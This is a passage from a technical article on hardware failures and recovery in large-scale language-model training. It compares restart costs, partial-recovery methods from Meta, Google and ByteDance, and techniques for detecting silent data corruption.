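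Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, expect restarts to become the main source of lost training time above 100,000 GPUs. They project that a cluster of 600,000 would have a failure every five minutes and might need more than an hour for each restart, so it would hardly train at all. Nobody has run a job that large, but the projection is plausible for software that scales as Meta's did. If connection setup time grew another 12-fold with another roughly sixfold increase in GPUs, from 98,000 to 600,000, setup alone would take 40 minutes.

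### Meta's estimate of 44%

If a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, then by the reckoning of Salpekar and colleagues only 8 minutes in every 18 go to training:

(18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

This is a calculation, and Meta has not published the record of a full run at that level. Both inputs are somewhat pessimistic, because 18 minutes is shorter than most other data suggest and 10 minutes is the maximum restart time in the paper.

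The subtraction also assumes that failures happen exactly 18 minutes apart. Real failures are irregular, and some happen while the job is already restarting, so two failures close together lose less time than two full restarts. At any moment, the job is training only if no failure has occurred in the last R minutes. If failures are random, the probability of that is e^(−R/M), which is 57% when R is 10 minutes and M is 18. For short restarts, the two methods give almost the same answer. Kokolis and colleagues state that their formula holds only when R + T/2 is much shorter than M, and here R alone is more than half of M.

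Meta's calculation leaves out redone work, which lowers the figure further. A fully synchronous job that saved only every 33 minutes, as the system of Salpekar and colleagues does, would have a 16% chance of reaching the next checkpoint without a failure, so it would usually have to repeat the same stretch. The appendix to *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, has a formula for this case. By that formula, effective training time would be 34% even if restarts were instant, and about 20% with 10-minute restarts.

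That test is too harsh because Meta's engineers chose that interval for a system that seldom needs a full restart. In an ordinary synchronous job, they would save more often. The last column of this table assumes 5-second saves at the interval Young's rule recommends. All the figures assume 10-minute restarts.

| Mean time between failures | Meta's subtraction | Random failures | Random failures, with saving and redone work |
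|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 57% | 52% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 72% | 66% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 82% | 77% |

At the better-supported intervals of 30 to 50 minutes, a fully synchronous job would keep roughly 66% to 77% of its time. That is much better than 44%, but it still means losing between a quarter and a third of a very expensive cluster. So Meta's case against restarting the whole job doesn't depend on its most pessimistic numbers. (With Meta's remedy, in which most of the job keeps training during a repair, Salpekar and colleagues calculate 80% for the 18-minute case.)

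### What developers have reported

Developers report much higher percentages for actual runs, but all of those runs used far fewer than 100,000 GPUs. The last column below is calculated from the others by dividing the lost time by the number of stops.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between stops | Effective training time | Implied loss per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | Over 90% | Under 17 minutes |
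| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% | 5 to 8 minutes |
| ByteDance's three-month job | 9,600 | About 12 hours | Up to 97% | About 22 minutes |
| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77%, or 83% without time lent to other work | About 47 minutes |

The companies may count effective training time differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't specify whether redone steps count as useful training. Reflection's engineers say they count only steps that remain in the final model's history. ByteDance's 97% is the peak of its running average. Late in training, that average fell slightly after engineers installed new code for longer passages of text and several failures followed.

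ByteDance, on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta, on 32,000, report nearly the same percentage of effective training time. ByteDance's job lost about three or four times as much time per stop as Meta's but stopped only about a fifth as often. An effective training time of 97% on 10,000 GPUs is therefore no evidence that a team could run 100,000. If failures came every 30 minutes and ByteDance's job still lost 22 minutes per stop, its 97% would fall to about 48%. Meta's job, losing 5 to 8 minutes per stop, would stay between 77% and 85%.

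Rare, difficult faults raise these averages. At ByteDance, the mean time from locating a fault to a successful restart was 93 seconds for CUDA errors but 71 minutes for invalid numerical values. The Beam run lost about 80 hours, not counting time when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, but its 103 recoveries would have taken only about 17 hours if each had lasted the median of 9.7 minutes. Redone work and a minority of very long stoppages must account for most of the difference.

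Before the last fifth of the Beam run's steps, Reflection's engineers stopped the job and installed all their accumulated fixes. They had adjusted the alert thresholds, changed how often the job saved checkpoints, and improved the detection of bad hardware. Effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Luck may have contributed, since the later period lasted only 3.4 days. But the GPUs were of the same kind throughout, so much of the earlier loss evidently came from immature software and procedures.

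### Will hardware failures limit scaling?

Epoch AI argues that they won't. Its analysis starts from Llama 3's record, which works out to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and one with a million would have a failure every 3 minutes. Like Young's rule, the analysis counts the time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work.

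Epoch AI calculates the saving time from the size of the model. Llama 3 405B and its optimizer state take up about 4,860 gigabytes, and Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so a save takes about 2.5 seconds. The best interval between saves is then about four minutes, and the loss is 2.1% of Llama 3's training time. Failures become more frequent as the number of GPUs grows, and Epoch AI considers training to break down when the average time between failures is no longer than one save. For a model of Llama 3's size, this happens at about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its state into the memory of four others, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. Epoch AI finds no practical limit for models that grow along with the cluster.

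Epoch AI's assumed failure rate is reasonably close to reported rates. Meta's figure of 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs implies one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, which is worse than Epoch AI assumed, but the recurring 32,000-GPU job had a lower rate, with one failure per 83,000 GPU-hours or so. Epoch AI's assumptions about saving also remain reasonable. It wrote that only Google had demonstrated recovery from copies in memory, and ByteDance has since used a version of this method in production. Epoch AI's estimate that spare machines would take up less than 1% of a cluster is also consistent with ByteDance's four spares per 1,024 machines.

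Meta's measurements contradict Epoch AI's analysis of recovery time. Epoch AI estimates that recovery takes about 5 minutes, the time needed for 128 replicas to read the saved state from storage, but leaves this out of its formula for lost training time. With one failure every three hours, 5 minutes would add 2.8 percentage points to Llama 3's lost training time, more than the 2.1% the formula gives. Meta's restarts at 98,000 GPUs took up to twice as long because of connection setup, which Epoch AI doesn't count. Connection setup slowed down a great deal as the number of GPUs grew, while checkpoint loading barely slowed down.

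Omitting restart time matters much more on a larger cluster. On 100,000 GPUs, at Epoch AI's failure rate, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work would take about 5% of the time, while 10-minute restarts would take about 28%. The omission affects the maximum cluster size even more. If training breaks down when the average gap between failures shrinks to the length of a restart, a fully synchronous job with 10-minute restarts would reach that limit at 300,000 GPUs rather than 70 million. At Meta's higher failure rate, the limit would be 180,000.

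Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for checkpoints, which need not limit even very large jobs. Whether it holds for hardware failures in general depends on how much of the job has to restart and how fast. For example, a one-minute restart would raise the limit from 300,000 GPUs to 3 million.

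## Partial recovery: training on while one part is repaired

In a full restart, one faulty GPU forces tens of thousands of healthy ones to shut down, reconnect and reload. Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), a method from Salpekar and colleagues at Meta, restarts only the replica that contains the failed GPU while the other replicas keep training.

### How a replica leaves and returns

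Under Meta's standard scheme, when a GPU fails, its piece of the training state is lost. With FT-HSDP, the GPUs within a replica still divide the state, but each replica holds a full copy, so the other replicas have the missing piece. Si and colleagues describe an earlier version with replicas of about 4,000 GPUs.

In each step, every GPU combines its gradient with those of the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas. This collective operation is the only communication between replicas, so removing one replica changes only which GPUs take part in it.

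NCCL can't easily change its members during a job. GPUs drive most of its communication, but they are badly suited to logic with many special cases, such as telling a failed peer from a broken network card. An earlier Meta prototype had to reboot every server to rebuild the connections, which took several minutes and cancelled most of the benefit. Meta's engineers therefore wrote their own gradient exchange, Fault Tolerant All Reduce, in which the CPU manages connections and handles errors while the GPU moves and adds the gradients. In benchmarks it ran about as fast as NCCL.

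Suppose that a GPU in replica 3 dies during step 99:

1. The GPUs that exchange gradients with it wait. After 60 seconds, the software declares it dead.
2. In each surviving replica, the lead GPU checks whether all the others finished the exchange. If they did, the replica updates its weights and moves on to step 100. If not, it discards its gradients and repeats step 99. It has nothing to undo, because none of its weights have changed yet.
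3. The surviving replicas agree on a new list of members through a coordination service, and training continues without replica 3.
4. Meanwhile, the system replaces the faulty server and restarts all of replica 3.
5. Replica 3 rejoins at the start of a later step, n. While the others compute step n, it copies the weights and optimizer state that they had at the end of step n − 1.
6. At the end of step n, replica 3 contributes a gradient of zero.

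The zero gradient works because an update depends only on the old weights, the optimizer state and the sum of the gradients. Replica 3 has just copied the weights and optimizer state, and adding zero leaves the sum unchanged. Every replica therefore computes the same update and ends the step with the same weights. In most other replicated systems, a returning copy has to carry out all the work it missed, and the healthy copies often have to slow down or pause until it catches up. (If some replicas repeat step 99 while others move on, the late ones catch up in the same way.)

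If the copying takes longer than one step, about 20 seconds, the healthy replicas have to wait. Their servers place the state in CPU memory and send it separately from the GPUs' training traffic. Salpekar and colleagues report that waits were very rare. The agreement on members also has to be quick, because it happens at every step. When Meta's engineers emulated 100,000 GPUs on CPUs, the agreement first took 9 seconds, almost half a step. They cut that to 0.7 seconds, and it later took the same time on the real cluster.

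With more replicas, each failure removes a smaller part of the job, but every replica needs memory for a full copy of the model and optimizer state. With 12 replicas, each GPU holds 12 times as much of this data as it would if the whole job shared one copy. For a model of 2 trillion parameters, at the 12 bytes per parameter of Llama 3's checkpoints, that is about 3 gigabytes per GPU instead of a quarter of a gigabyte. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas and moved optimizer state into CPU memory. A GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte back.

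### The test on 98,000 GPUs

In Meta's single full-size test, spread over four buildings, 12 replicas, each on 8,192 H100s, trained a model with several trillion parameters. Each GPU ran at about 450 trillion operations per second, the same as without the new method. After engineers shut down one replica, the GPUs in the other 11 kept up that rate, so the whole job slowed by a twelfth. When the replica returned, all 12 ran at the original rate again.

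The failure stopped the whole job for about three minutes. The engineers had expected about half that: the 60-second timeout, a few seconds to reconnect and one repeated step. Software that prevents sudden changes in the data center's power demand added 45 seconds, and a bug that unnecessarily reconfigured the gradient exchange added another 45. The engineers have since fixed the bug and worked around the power delay.

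The replica's return caused a second stall of about 100 seconds. A recovering replica can do much of its slow first-step preparation before it rejoins, but it can't load its first batch of data until afterward. The other replicas may also have to wait for it if it joins late in a step.

These stalls determine how much training time the method saves. Let M be the time between failures, R the time to repair a replica, S the part of R during which all replicas stand still, and N the number of replicas. Then

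effective training time = [(M − R) + (R − S) × (N − 1)/N] / M

With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute repair, a 3-minute stall and 12 replicas, this is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This is Meta's main result, compared with 44% for restarting the whole job. The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%, but that is clearly a misprint for 11/12, because 11 of the 12 replicas are running.

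The 3-minute stall is harder to justify. In the test, training stalled for 3 minutes at the failure and another 100 seconds when the part returned, about 4.7 minutes in total, which gives 72%. If the two fixes work as expected, the total falls to about 3.2 minutes and the result rises to 79%. The 80% figure is therefore a reasonable forecast for the repaired software, but the test supports only 72%. The table extends both cases to the longer intervals that are more likely on a mature cluster.

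| Time between failures | Whole job restarts (10 minutes) | One replica restarts, stalls as measured | One replica restarts, 3-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 72% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 83% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 90% | 93% |

A full restart loses 10 minutes of the whole job's work per failure. Meta's method, as measured, loses about 5.1 minutes, of which 4.7 come from the stalls and 0.4 from the missing replica. Going from 12 replicas to 20 would save about 11 seconds per failure, while a faster detector could save most of the 60-second timeout. Salpekar and colleagues plan to replace the timeout with their tool for finding faulty machines.

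The comparison leaves out redone work, which is a further advantage of the method, because the surviving replicas repeat at most one step.

However, the test covered only one failure at a time. If failures occur at random, every 18 minutes on average, there is a roughly 40% chance that a second replica will fail before the first is back. Some faults, such as a bug in shared code, affect all replicas at once, and the whole job still has to restart from a checkpoint.

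### Whether uneven data harm the model

While a replica is offline, each step trains on less data than planned. The gradient is noisier because it averages over fewer passages, but the learning rate still follows a schedule meant for the full amount. Over a long run with thousands of failures, this could conceivably produce a worse model. The model still sees all the data, because a returning replica resumes with the batch at which it failed.

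Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 H100s. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token) on 500 billion tokens and began killing replicas after 200 billion tokens. They varied the number of replicas killed at once, the length of each failure and the numerical precision. In the harshest setting, three replicas were down together for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps.

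They also tried lowering the learning rate during failures. One rule scaled it in proportion to the number of healthy replicas, and another in proportion to the square root of that number, which matches how gradient noise changes with the amount of data. With 11 of 12 replicas running, the first rule cuts the learning rate by 8% and the second by 4%. The square-root rule generally worked better.

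Over the whole run, neither the training loss nor the scores on four outside test sets (coding, reasoning, math and general text) differed noticeably from those of an undisturbed run. At a finer scale, the loss fluctuated after failures, and more so when three replicas failed together. The square-root rule smoothed these fluctuations, but the models returned to the baseline even without it.

Extrapolating from the small tests to full scale is risky, partly because the full-size model was about a thousand times larger and of a different type. Failures would also follow a different pattern. With 20-second steps and a failure every 18 minutes, a full-size job would lose a replica every 54 steps and get it back about 30 steps later. The harshest small test removed far more computing power but changed the number of replicas far less often. Salpekar and colleagues defend the extrapolation on practical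 grounds, since almost nobody can afford several full-size runs for comparison, and developers routinely use small runs to choose training settings.

A later Google experiment covers frequent changes better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and shrank the batch whenever a simulated failure removed some of the chips. They assumed each chip fails once a year, or one failure every 3.5 minutes across 150,000 chips and every 26 seconds across 1.2 million.

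| Simulated chips | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| 150,000 | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| 1.2 million | 69.7 | 59.4 |

The differences are small and don't all point the same way. Together, the two experiments suggest that serious harm is unlikely, though both used models far smaller than those that need 100,000 GPUs. A developer can also avoid the problem by having the remaining replicas each process more data. Amazon's cloud training service does this, keeping the total batch size constant when replicas leave, according to AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*.

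### Google's production run on fewer slices

The best evidence that partial recovery works in a real run comes from Google's training of its Gemini 2.5 models. Google used several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, spread over multiple data centers. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected "slice", a block of connected chips, and continued on the others.

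Reorganizing the job took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken 10 minutes or more. The job then ran at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovered. Google's engineers found this method relatively simple to build because a single program, part of a system called Pathways, controls all the chips.

The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time, or roughly two minutes an hour, went to these reorganizations, which would fit four reorganizations of 30 seconds each. The other half was lost to rare cases in which the recovery method itself failed. Meta's forecast may therefore be too optimistic, because it assumes that every recovery succeeds.

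The 93.4% also slightly overstates effective training time, because about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks that engineers used to debug the model. Excluding those steps leaves roughly 89%, still well above Meta's 72% to 80%, at what may have been a similar failure rate. *Gemini 2.5* gives neither the total number of chips nor the memory overhead, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

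Google's public training software offers a version of the method that goes back to a checkpoint, and the company's *What happens when one machine dies* describes two modes. In "replica resize", the surviving slices reload the last checkpoint and continue at reduced speed, while in "pause and resume" they wait for the failed slice to return. In a demonstration of pause and resume on 48 chips, training restarted 1 minute and 50 seconds after an engineer killed one worker. Waiting for a replacement took about 50 seconds of that, and the job lost 88 steps, or roughly 14 seconds of work.

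Decoupled DiLoCo goes further than dropping a slice by dividing the chips into groups, called learners, that train without waiting for each other. Each learner regularly sends parts of its weights to a central program on CPUs, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. If one learner fails, the others don't stop at all. For 150,000 chips at the same failure rate as before, Douillard and colleagues calculate that 72% of the cluster's time would be useful if the whole job stopped for each failure, 88% if it dropped slices, and 98% with eight learners.

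These percentages come from a simulation, but the engineers also trained real models of up to 9 billion parameters this way, with results close to those of ordinary training. The method needs extra CPU servers and memory. It also lets the learners' weights differ slightly between merges, whereas Meta keeps its replicas identical.

AWS announced in December 2025 that Amazon had trained its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of accelerators, using a system that restores lost state from healthy machines. AWS says the system cut downtime by over 80% in internal studies, but those studies used between 16 and just over 2,000 GPUs, and AWS gives no failure record for the Nova runs.

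### Making a full restart cheaper

ByteDance still stops the whole job after a failure, but Wan and colleagues have made the stop much shorter by keeping warm spare machines in a low-power state. The training program on each spare pauses just before joining the job and continues when the controller activates the machine. In a job on 1,024 machines, the idle spares add about 0.4% to the machine count.

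The engineers also change the training code without giving up the machines. On 16,384 GPUs, such an update took 65 seconds, less than a tenth of the time needed to requeue the job and only 19 seconds longer than on 2,048 GPUs. Keeping the same machines also makes it easier to find the cause if the job fails again, because only the code has changed.

To save a checkpoint at every step, each GPU sends its backup to another machine in small pieces when the network would otherwise be idle. The software places the backup outside all of the GPU's parallel groups so that ByteDance could remove a whole pipeline group without losing both the original and the backup.

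Making such backups can delay training. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods on 8 GPUs and found that copying state into another machine's memory slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the job divided its work. The tests were too small to predict the slowdown on a large cluster, but they show why other systems may not match ByteDance's overhead of under 0.9%.

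ByteDance's approach might compete with Meta's even on 100,000 GPUs. If ByteDance could restart the whole job in five minutes, each failure would lose about as much training time as in Meta's test. But Meta needed 200 seconds at that scale just to set up connections, which would leave only about 100 seconds for the rest of the restart. Meta's planned fixes would also cut its loss to less than four minutes per failure.

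*Leto* (2026) handles failures that kill a training process but leave the hardware usable. A separate process keeps the current weights in GPU memory, where they survive the crash, and a standby training process on the same GPU takes over, so the job doesn't have to reload a checkpoint or repeat finished steps. On up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems in the comparison. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one such failure every 10 minutes, training stayed productive more than 95% of the time.

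Leto uses CPU memory to store the data it needs to reconstruct damaged weights. Its standby process also uses GPU memory, which it releases when training needs the space. Leto can't help when a machine needs repair. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs, but *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which it could resolve 73%, so the benefit would vary a lot between clusters.

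### Redundant computing

Lee and colleagues propose computing some of the data more than once, so that a failure removes nothing from the gradient. In their method, SPARe, the system assigns each share of a step's data to r replicas instead of one. At first, each replica computes only the first share on its list. After a failure, the software reorders the lists so that the survivors can cover all the shares in two rounds, and each of them then computes two shares per step. The job needs a full restart only when all r replicas with the same share have failed. With N replicas, the average number of failures before that happens is approximately

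(Γ(1/r) / r) × N^(1 − 1/r)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. For 600 replicas and r = 8, this is about 250 failures. At one failure every five minutes, the job would run for about 21 hours between full restarts.

Lee and colleagues simulated 600,000 GPUs with that failure rate and hour-long restarts. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures. With plain replication, in which each replica always computes all of its assigned shares, it took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long.

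The simulation didn't include a method like Meta's, which leaves out the missing gradient. On 100,000 GPUs, one failed replica would slow Meta's job by a twelfth, whereas with SPARe all the other replicas would do twice the work and each step would take almost twice as long. SPARe does use exactly the planned data in every step, but that would be worth the slowdown only if uneven data damaged large models, and the small-scale tests show little sign of that.

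## Silent faults: wrong numbers without an error message

The recovery methods of Meta, Google and ByteDance all begin when software detects a failure. But a defective GPU can return a wrong number and keep running. Engineers learn of the fault later, if at all, usually because the training loss jumps or a NaN appears ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic such as infinity minus infinity).

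A jump in the loss or a NaN has three main possible causes. A chip may have silently corrupted a number, the software may contain a bug, or the training method may be unstable, for example because the learning rate is too high or a batch contains strange data. Engineers would replace a machine in the first case, correct the code in the second, and change the learning rate or skip some data in the third, so a wrong diagnosis wastes time and leaves the fault in place. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced three NaN incidents to infrastructure and one to users' code.

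### Why the causes look alike

Two cases from ByteDance show how a defective chip can be mistaken for either of the other causes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption. In one case, a GPU made an error while sorting a mixture-of-experts model's tokens into groups for the different experts, and the job crashed a few lines of code later with a message about mismatched array sizes. Developers suspected a bug because the message pointed to the line that crashed, but the code there was correct.

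In the second case, the training loss suddenly spiked. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint. Runs 1 and 2 both spiked, which suggested a problem with the data or the method, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps. A repeatable bug would have caused a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers took the machines offline and found a defective GPU.

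A software bug can also look like a hardware fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, ByteDance's system for catching silent corruption during training. One of its alarms came from healthy hardware. The training software had read invalid input and written outside its own memory, which changed a result as a faulty chip would.

Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually blame software first, because silent hardware faults are rare, and often spend days or weeks searching before they consider the hardware.

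### How one wrong number reaches every GPU

The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. Developers commonly train in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. An error in a fraction bit changes the number by at most half. An error in the exponent can be enormous. If exponent bit j flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

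2^(2^j)

so the lowest exponent bit (j = 0) doubles it, while bit 5 multiplies it by about 4 billion.

The collective operation then adds the wrong number to the gradients from all the other replicas. Averaging makes a small error harmless. With Llama 3's 128 replicas, a 5% error in one replica's gradient becomes an error of roughly 0.04% in the average. But a number such as 10²⁰ is still huge after dividing by 128, and a NaN stays a NaN whatever the software adds to it. Every replica then applies the same faulty update, so their weights still match, and comparing them doesn't reveal which machine made the error.

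Developers normally limit the damage from very large gradients by clipping them. If the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software shrinks the whole gradient:

clipped gradient = g × τ / ‖g‖

Clipping protects the weights from a huge move but loses the correct part of the gradient. If one entry is 10¹⁹ and the threshold is 1, clipping divides every other entry by 10¹⁹ as well. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that if the gradient's size is infinite, the factor τ / ‖g‖ is zero, and the software discards the work of every GPU for that step. The optimizer still moves the weights, using only its running average of past gradients, which may be out of date.

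In one experiment without gradient clipping, a single corrupted gradient ended all progress. AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so once that average became infinite, every later update to the affected weights was zero.

### Meta's seven servers

Seven servers caused the 37 numerical faults in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, each stopping it about five times on average. Meta's automation handled most other hardware faults, but Salpekar and colleagues report that numerical faults often needed a manual investigation lasting several hours to several days.

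In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All 32 belonged to a single expert in one layer. Because each part of the model has a known place in the cluster, the engineers could trace the damaged parameters to the server that held them, and diagnostic tools then confirmed the fault.

Published counts suggest that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a silent fault roughly every 15 to 35 hours. The six cases in Llama 3's 54 days amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and the 37 in Meta's later job to one per 1.5 million. AEGIS found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. Ordinary failures would be far more common, at one every 30 to 50 minutes, but investigating one silent fault could easily take longer than the time until the next.

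Meta's rates are probably too low, because they include only faults that somebody noticed. Of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, only three caused a visible training failure.

### The torch.sum bug in the GPT-4.5 run

The best-known silent fault of the period was a software bug, which OpenAI staff describe in their video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. They had started the run with several unresolved problems that seemed to have different causes because their symptoms differed. One was a crash that occurred only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which one speaker calls "very easy to dismiss". The team had built tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted data, machine learning mistakes and timing errors in its own code, but the cause remained unclear.

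The engineers listed their hypotheses and voted on them. According to Deciphr AI's quotations from the video, the correct one got the fewest votes. The fault was in "a simple summation", the torch.sum function in the public version of PyTorch. PyTorch is so widely used that a bug in its addition must have seemed much less likely than a mistake in OpenAI's new code or a bad chip in its new cluster.

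OpenAI's training job hit the bug because its code falls back on PyTorch's standard functions in corner cases where speed doesn't matter much. Otherwise, OpenAI's engineers mostly write their own GPU programs in a language called Triton. An engineer reading through the possible code paths noticed one that OpenAI's job reached but most PyTorch users probably never would. Somebody corrected the line, and all the outstanding bugs disappeared together, including those with seemingly unrelated symptoms.

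The bug caused crashes so rarely that they were hard to tell from hardware failures. If GPT-4.5's steps took about 20 seconds, as Meta's did, a crash every hundred to thousand steps would mean one every 33 minutes to five and a half hours. Hardware failures in large clusters occur at similar intervals, so engineers who just restarted the job after each crash would have had little reason to suspect a common cause.

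The quoted remarks describe crashes and lost effort but don't mention damage to the model. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the bug also led to "silent correctness failures", but offers no quotation or measurement to support this. A crash can protect the model, because the job goes back to a checkpoint and repeats the step, which removes the bad result. If the function sometimes returned a wrong sum without crashing, the error would have stayed in the weights. This is possible, but the evidence supports only the crashes. The quotations also don't identify a bug report or the PyTorch version that contains the fix.

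### Deterministic replay

The most direct test for a hardware fault, called deterministic replay, is to run the same computation again and compare the results bit for bit. This works only if healthy machines give identical results every time, but normally they don't.

Because computers round, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card can also change the order, because the communication software then combines the gradients by a different route.

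Engineers therefore have to fix the order of every addition, record the random choices and switch off features that pick the fastest method at run time. At ByteDance this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%. Meta runs its version as a test outside the main job, on one server at a time and with some attention optimizations disabled. The test trains for a fixed number of steps, saves a checkpoint, repeats the process, and compares the checkpoints to find servers where they differ.

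Replay separates some causes better than others:

| Cause | Repeat on the same machines | Repeat on healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Defective chip | Often a different result | A different result |
| Repeatable software bug | Same result | Same result |
| Software bug that depends on timing | Sometimes a different result | Sometimes a different result |
| Unstable training method | Same result | Same result |

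If repeating a computation gives a different result, engineers can rule out ordinary instability, and running it on a second machine helps them tell a bad chip from a timing bug. If the result stays the same, they still have to work out whether the cause is a software bug or an unstable training method.

Google has relied on replay longer than the other developers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the requirements for its training systems. Google said in *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two and used replay together with tests on idle and standby machines. Even so, finding a faulty machine in its earlier large runs could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps.

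Google checked for silent hardware corruption during the Gemini 2.5 training run. The system immediately replayed any step with suspicious metrics. Each chip also computed checksums, short numbers derived from its intermediate results, and the first mismatch showed which chip was at fault. According to *Gemini 2.5*, finding the faulty chip took a few minutes. The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed genuine hardware corruption.

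That is one confirmed corruption in about 6,700 steps. The other 94% of replays are just as useful for diagnosis, because they show that chips did not cause most of the steps that looked wrong.

### Finding the defective GPU

Standard hardware tests are a poor substitute for replaying the real job. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines behind an intermittent error that appeared only with a certain data type.

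Defective GPUs can pass such tests because they give wrong answers only under particular conditions. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication, where it occurred only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Another faulty GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the corruption returned a month later.

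Estimates of how many defective GPUs the tests catch vary widely. Wan and colleagues estimate that the vendor's diagnostics catch about 70%. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60%. In the trial by Lei and colleagues, vendor tests caught two of eight faulty machines and AEGIS caught all eight. Those machines had already passed ByteDance's screening before they entered the cluster, so the vendor tests' 25% success rate applies only to faults that survive a first round of testing.

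Testing new machines can't catch every silent fault either, because many develop with age. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues confirmed appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

ByteDance has tried several ways to find a faulty machine in a large job. In an earlier method, described by Wan and colleagues, engineers divide the machines into groups in two different ways and replay the job on each group. With 100 machines in a ten-by-ten grid, for example, they first run each row as a separate job and then each column. The faulty machine is where the bad row crosses the bad column. This is quick if the fault appears every time, but an intermittent fault may show up in only one of the two rounds, or in neither.

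Zheng and colleagues divide the job into two halves that process exactly the same data, so their results should match. Their software compares only the data that passes from one pipeline group to the next, and this check slows the job by about 3%. A mismatch narrows the fault to a small group of machines, which the engineers remove so that training can resume. They then look for the faulty GPU offline. ByteDance has handled 40 incidents this way and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

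Some faults are too rare to find practically by replay alone. Among the confirmed defective GPUs, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. The paper estimates that finding a fault that appears in one out of 10,000 replays would take almost three times as much computing as the entire training run if replay were the only method used.

AEGIS avoids much of this repetition by checking the original computation while it happens. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. One AEGIS method takes advantage of this by keeping a short fingerprint of each original result and checking that the recomputed one matches. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents.

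The other method uses a property of matrix multiplication. If C = A × B, then

C × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same sums by a much cheaper route. A mismatch suggests an error, but rounding also causes small mismatches, especially in 16-bit formats. AEGIS computes the sums at higher precision, then repeats the most suspicious calculations while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. The whole system slowed production training by 0.86%.

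### Whether corruption changes the finished model

To study how silent faults affect models, some researchers train on hardware known to be defective, which gives realistic errors but little control over them. Others deliberately flip bits on healthy hardware.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 15 defective servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from use with a healthy server. Both servers in each pair trained the same model on the same data with fully deterministic software, so any difference had to come from the fault. The pretraining model resembled Llama 3 8B.

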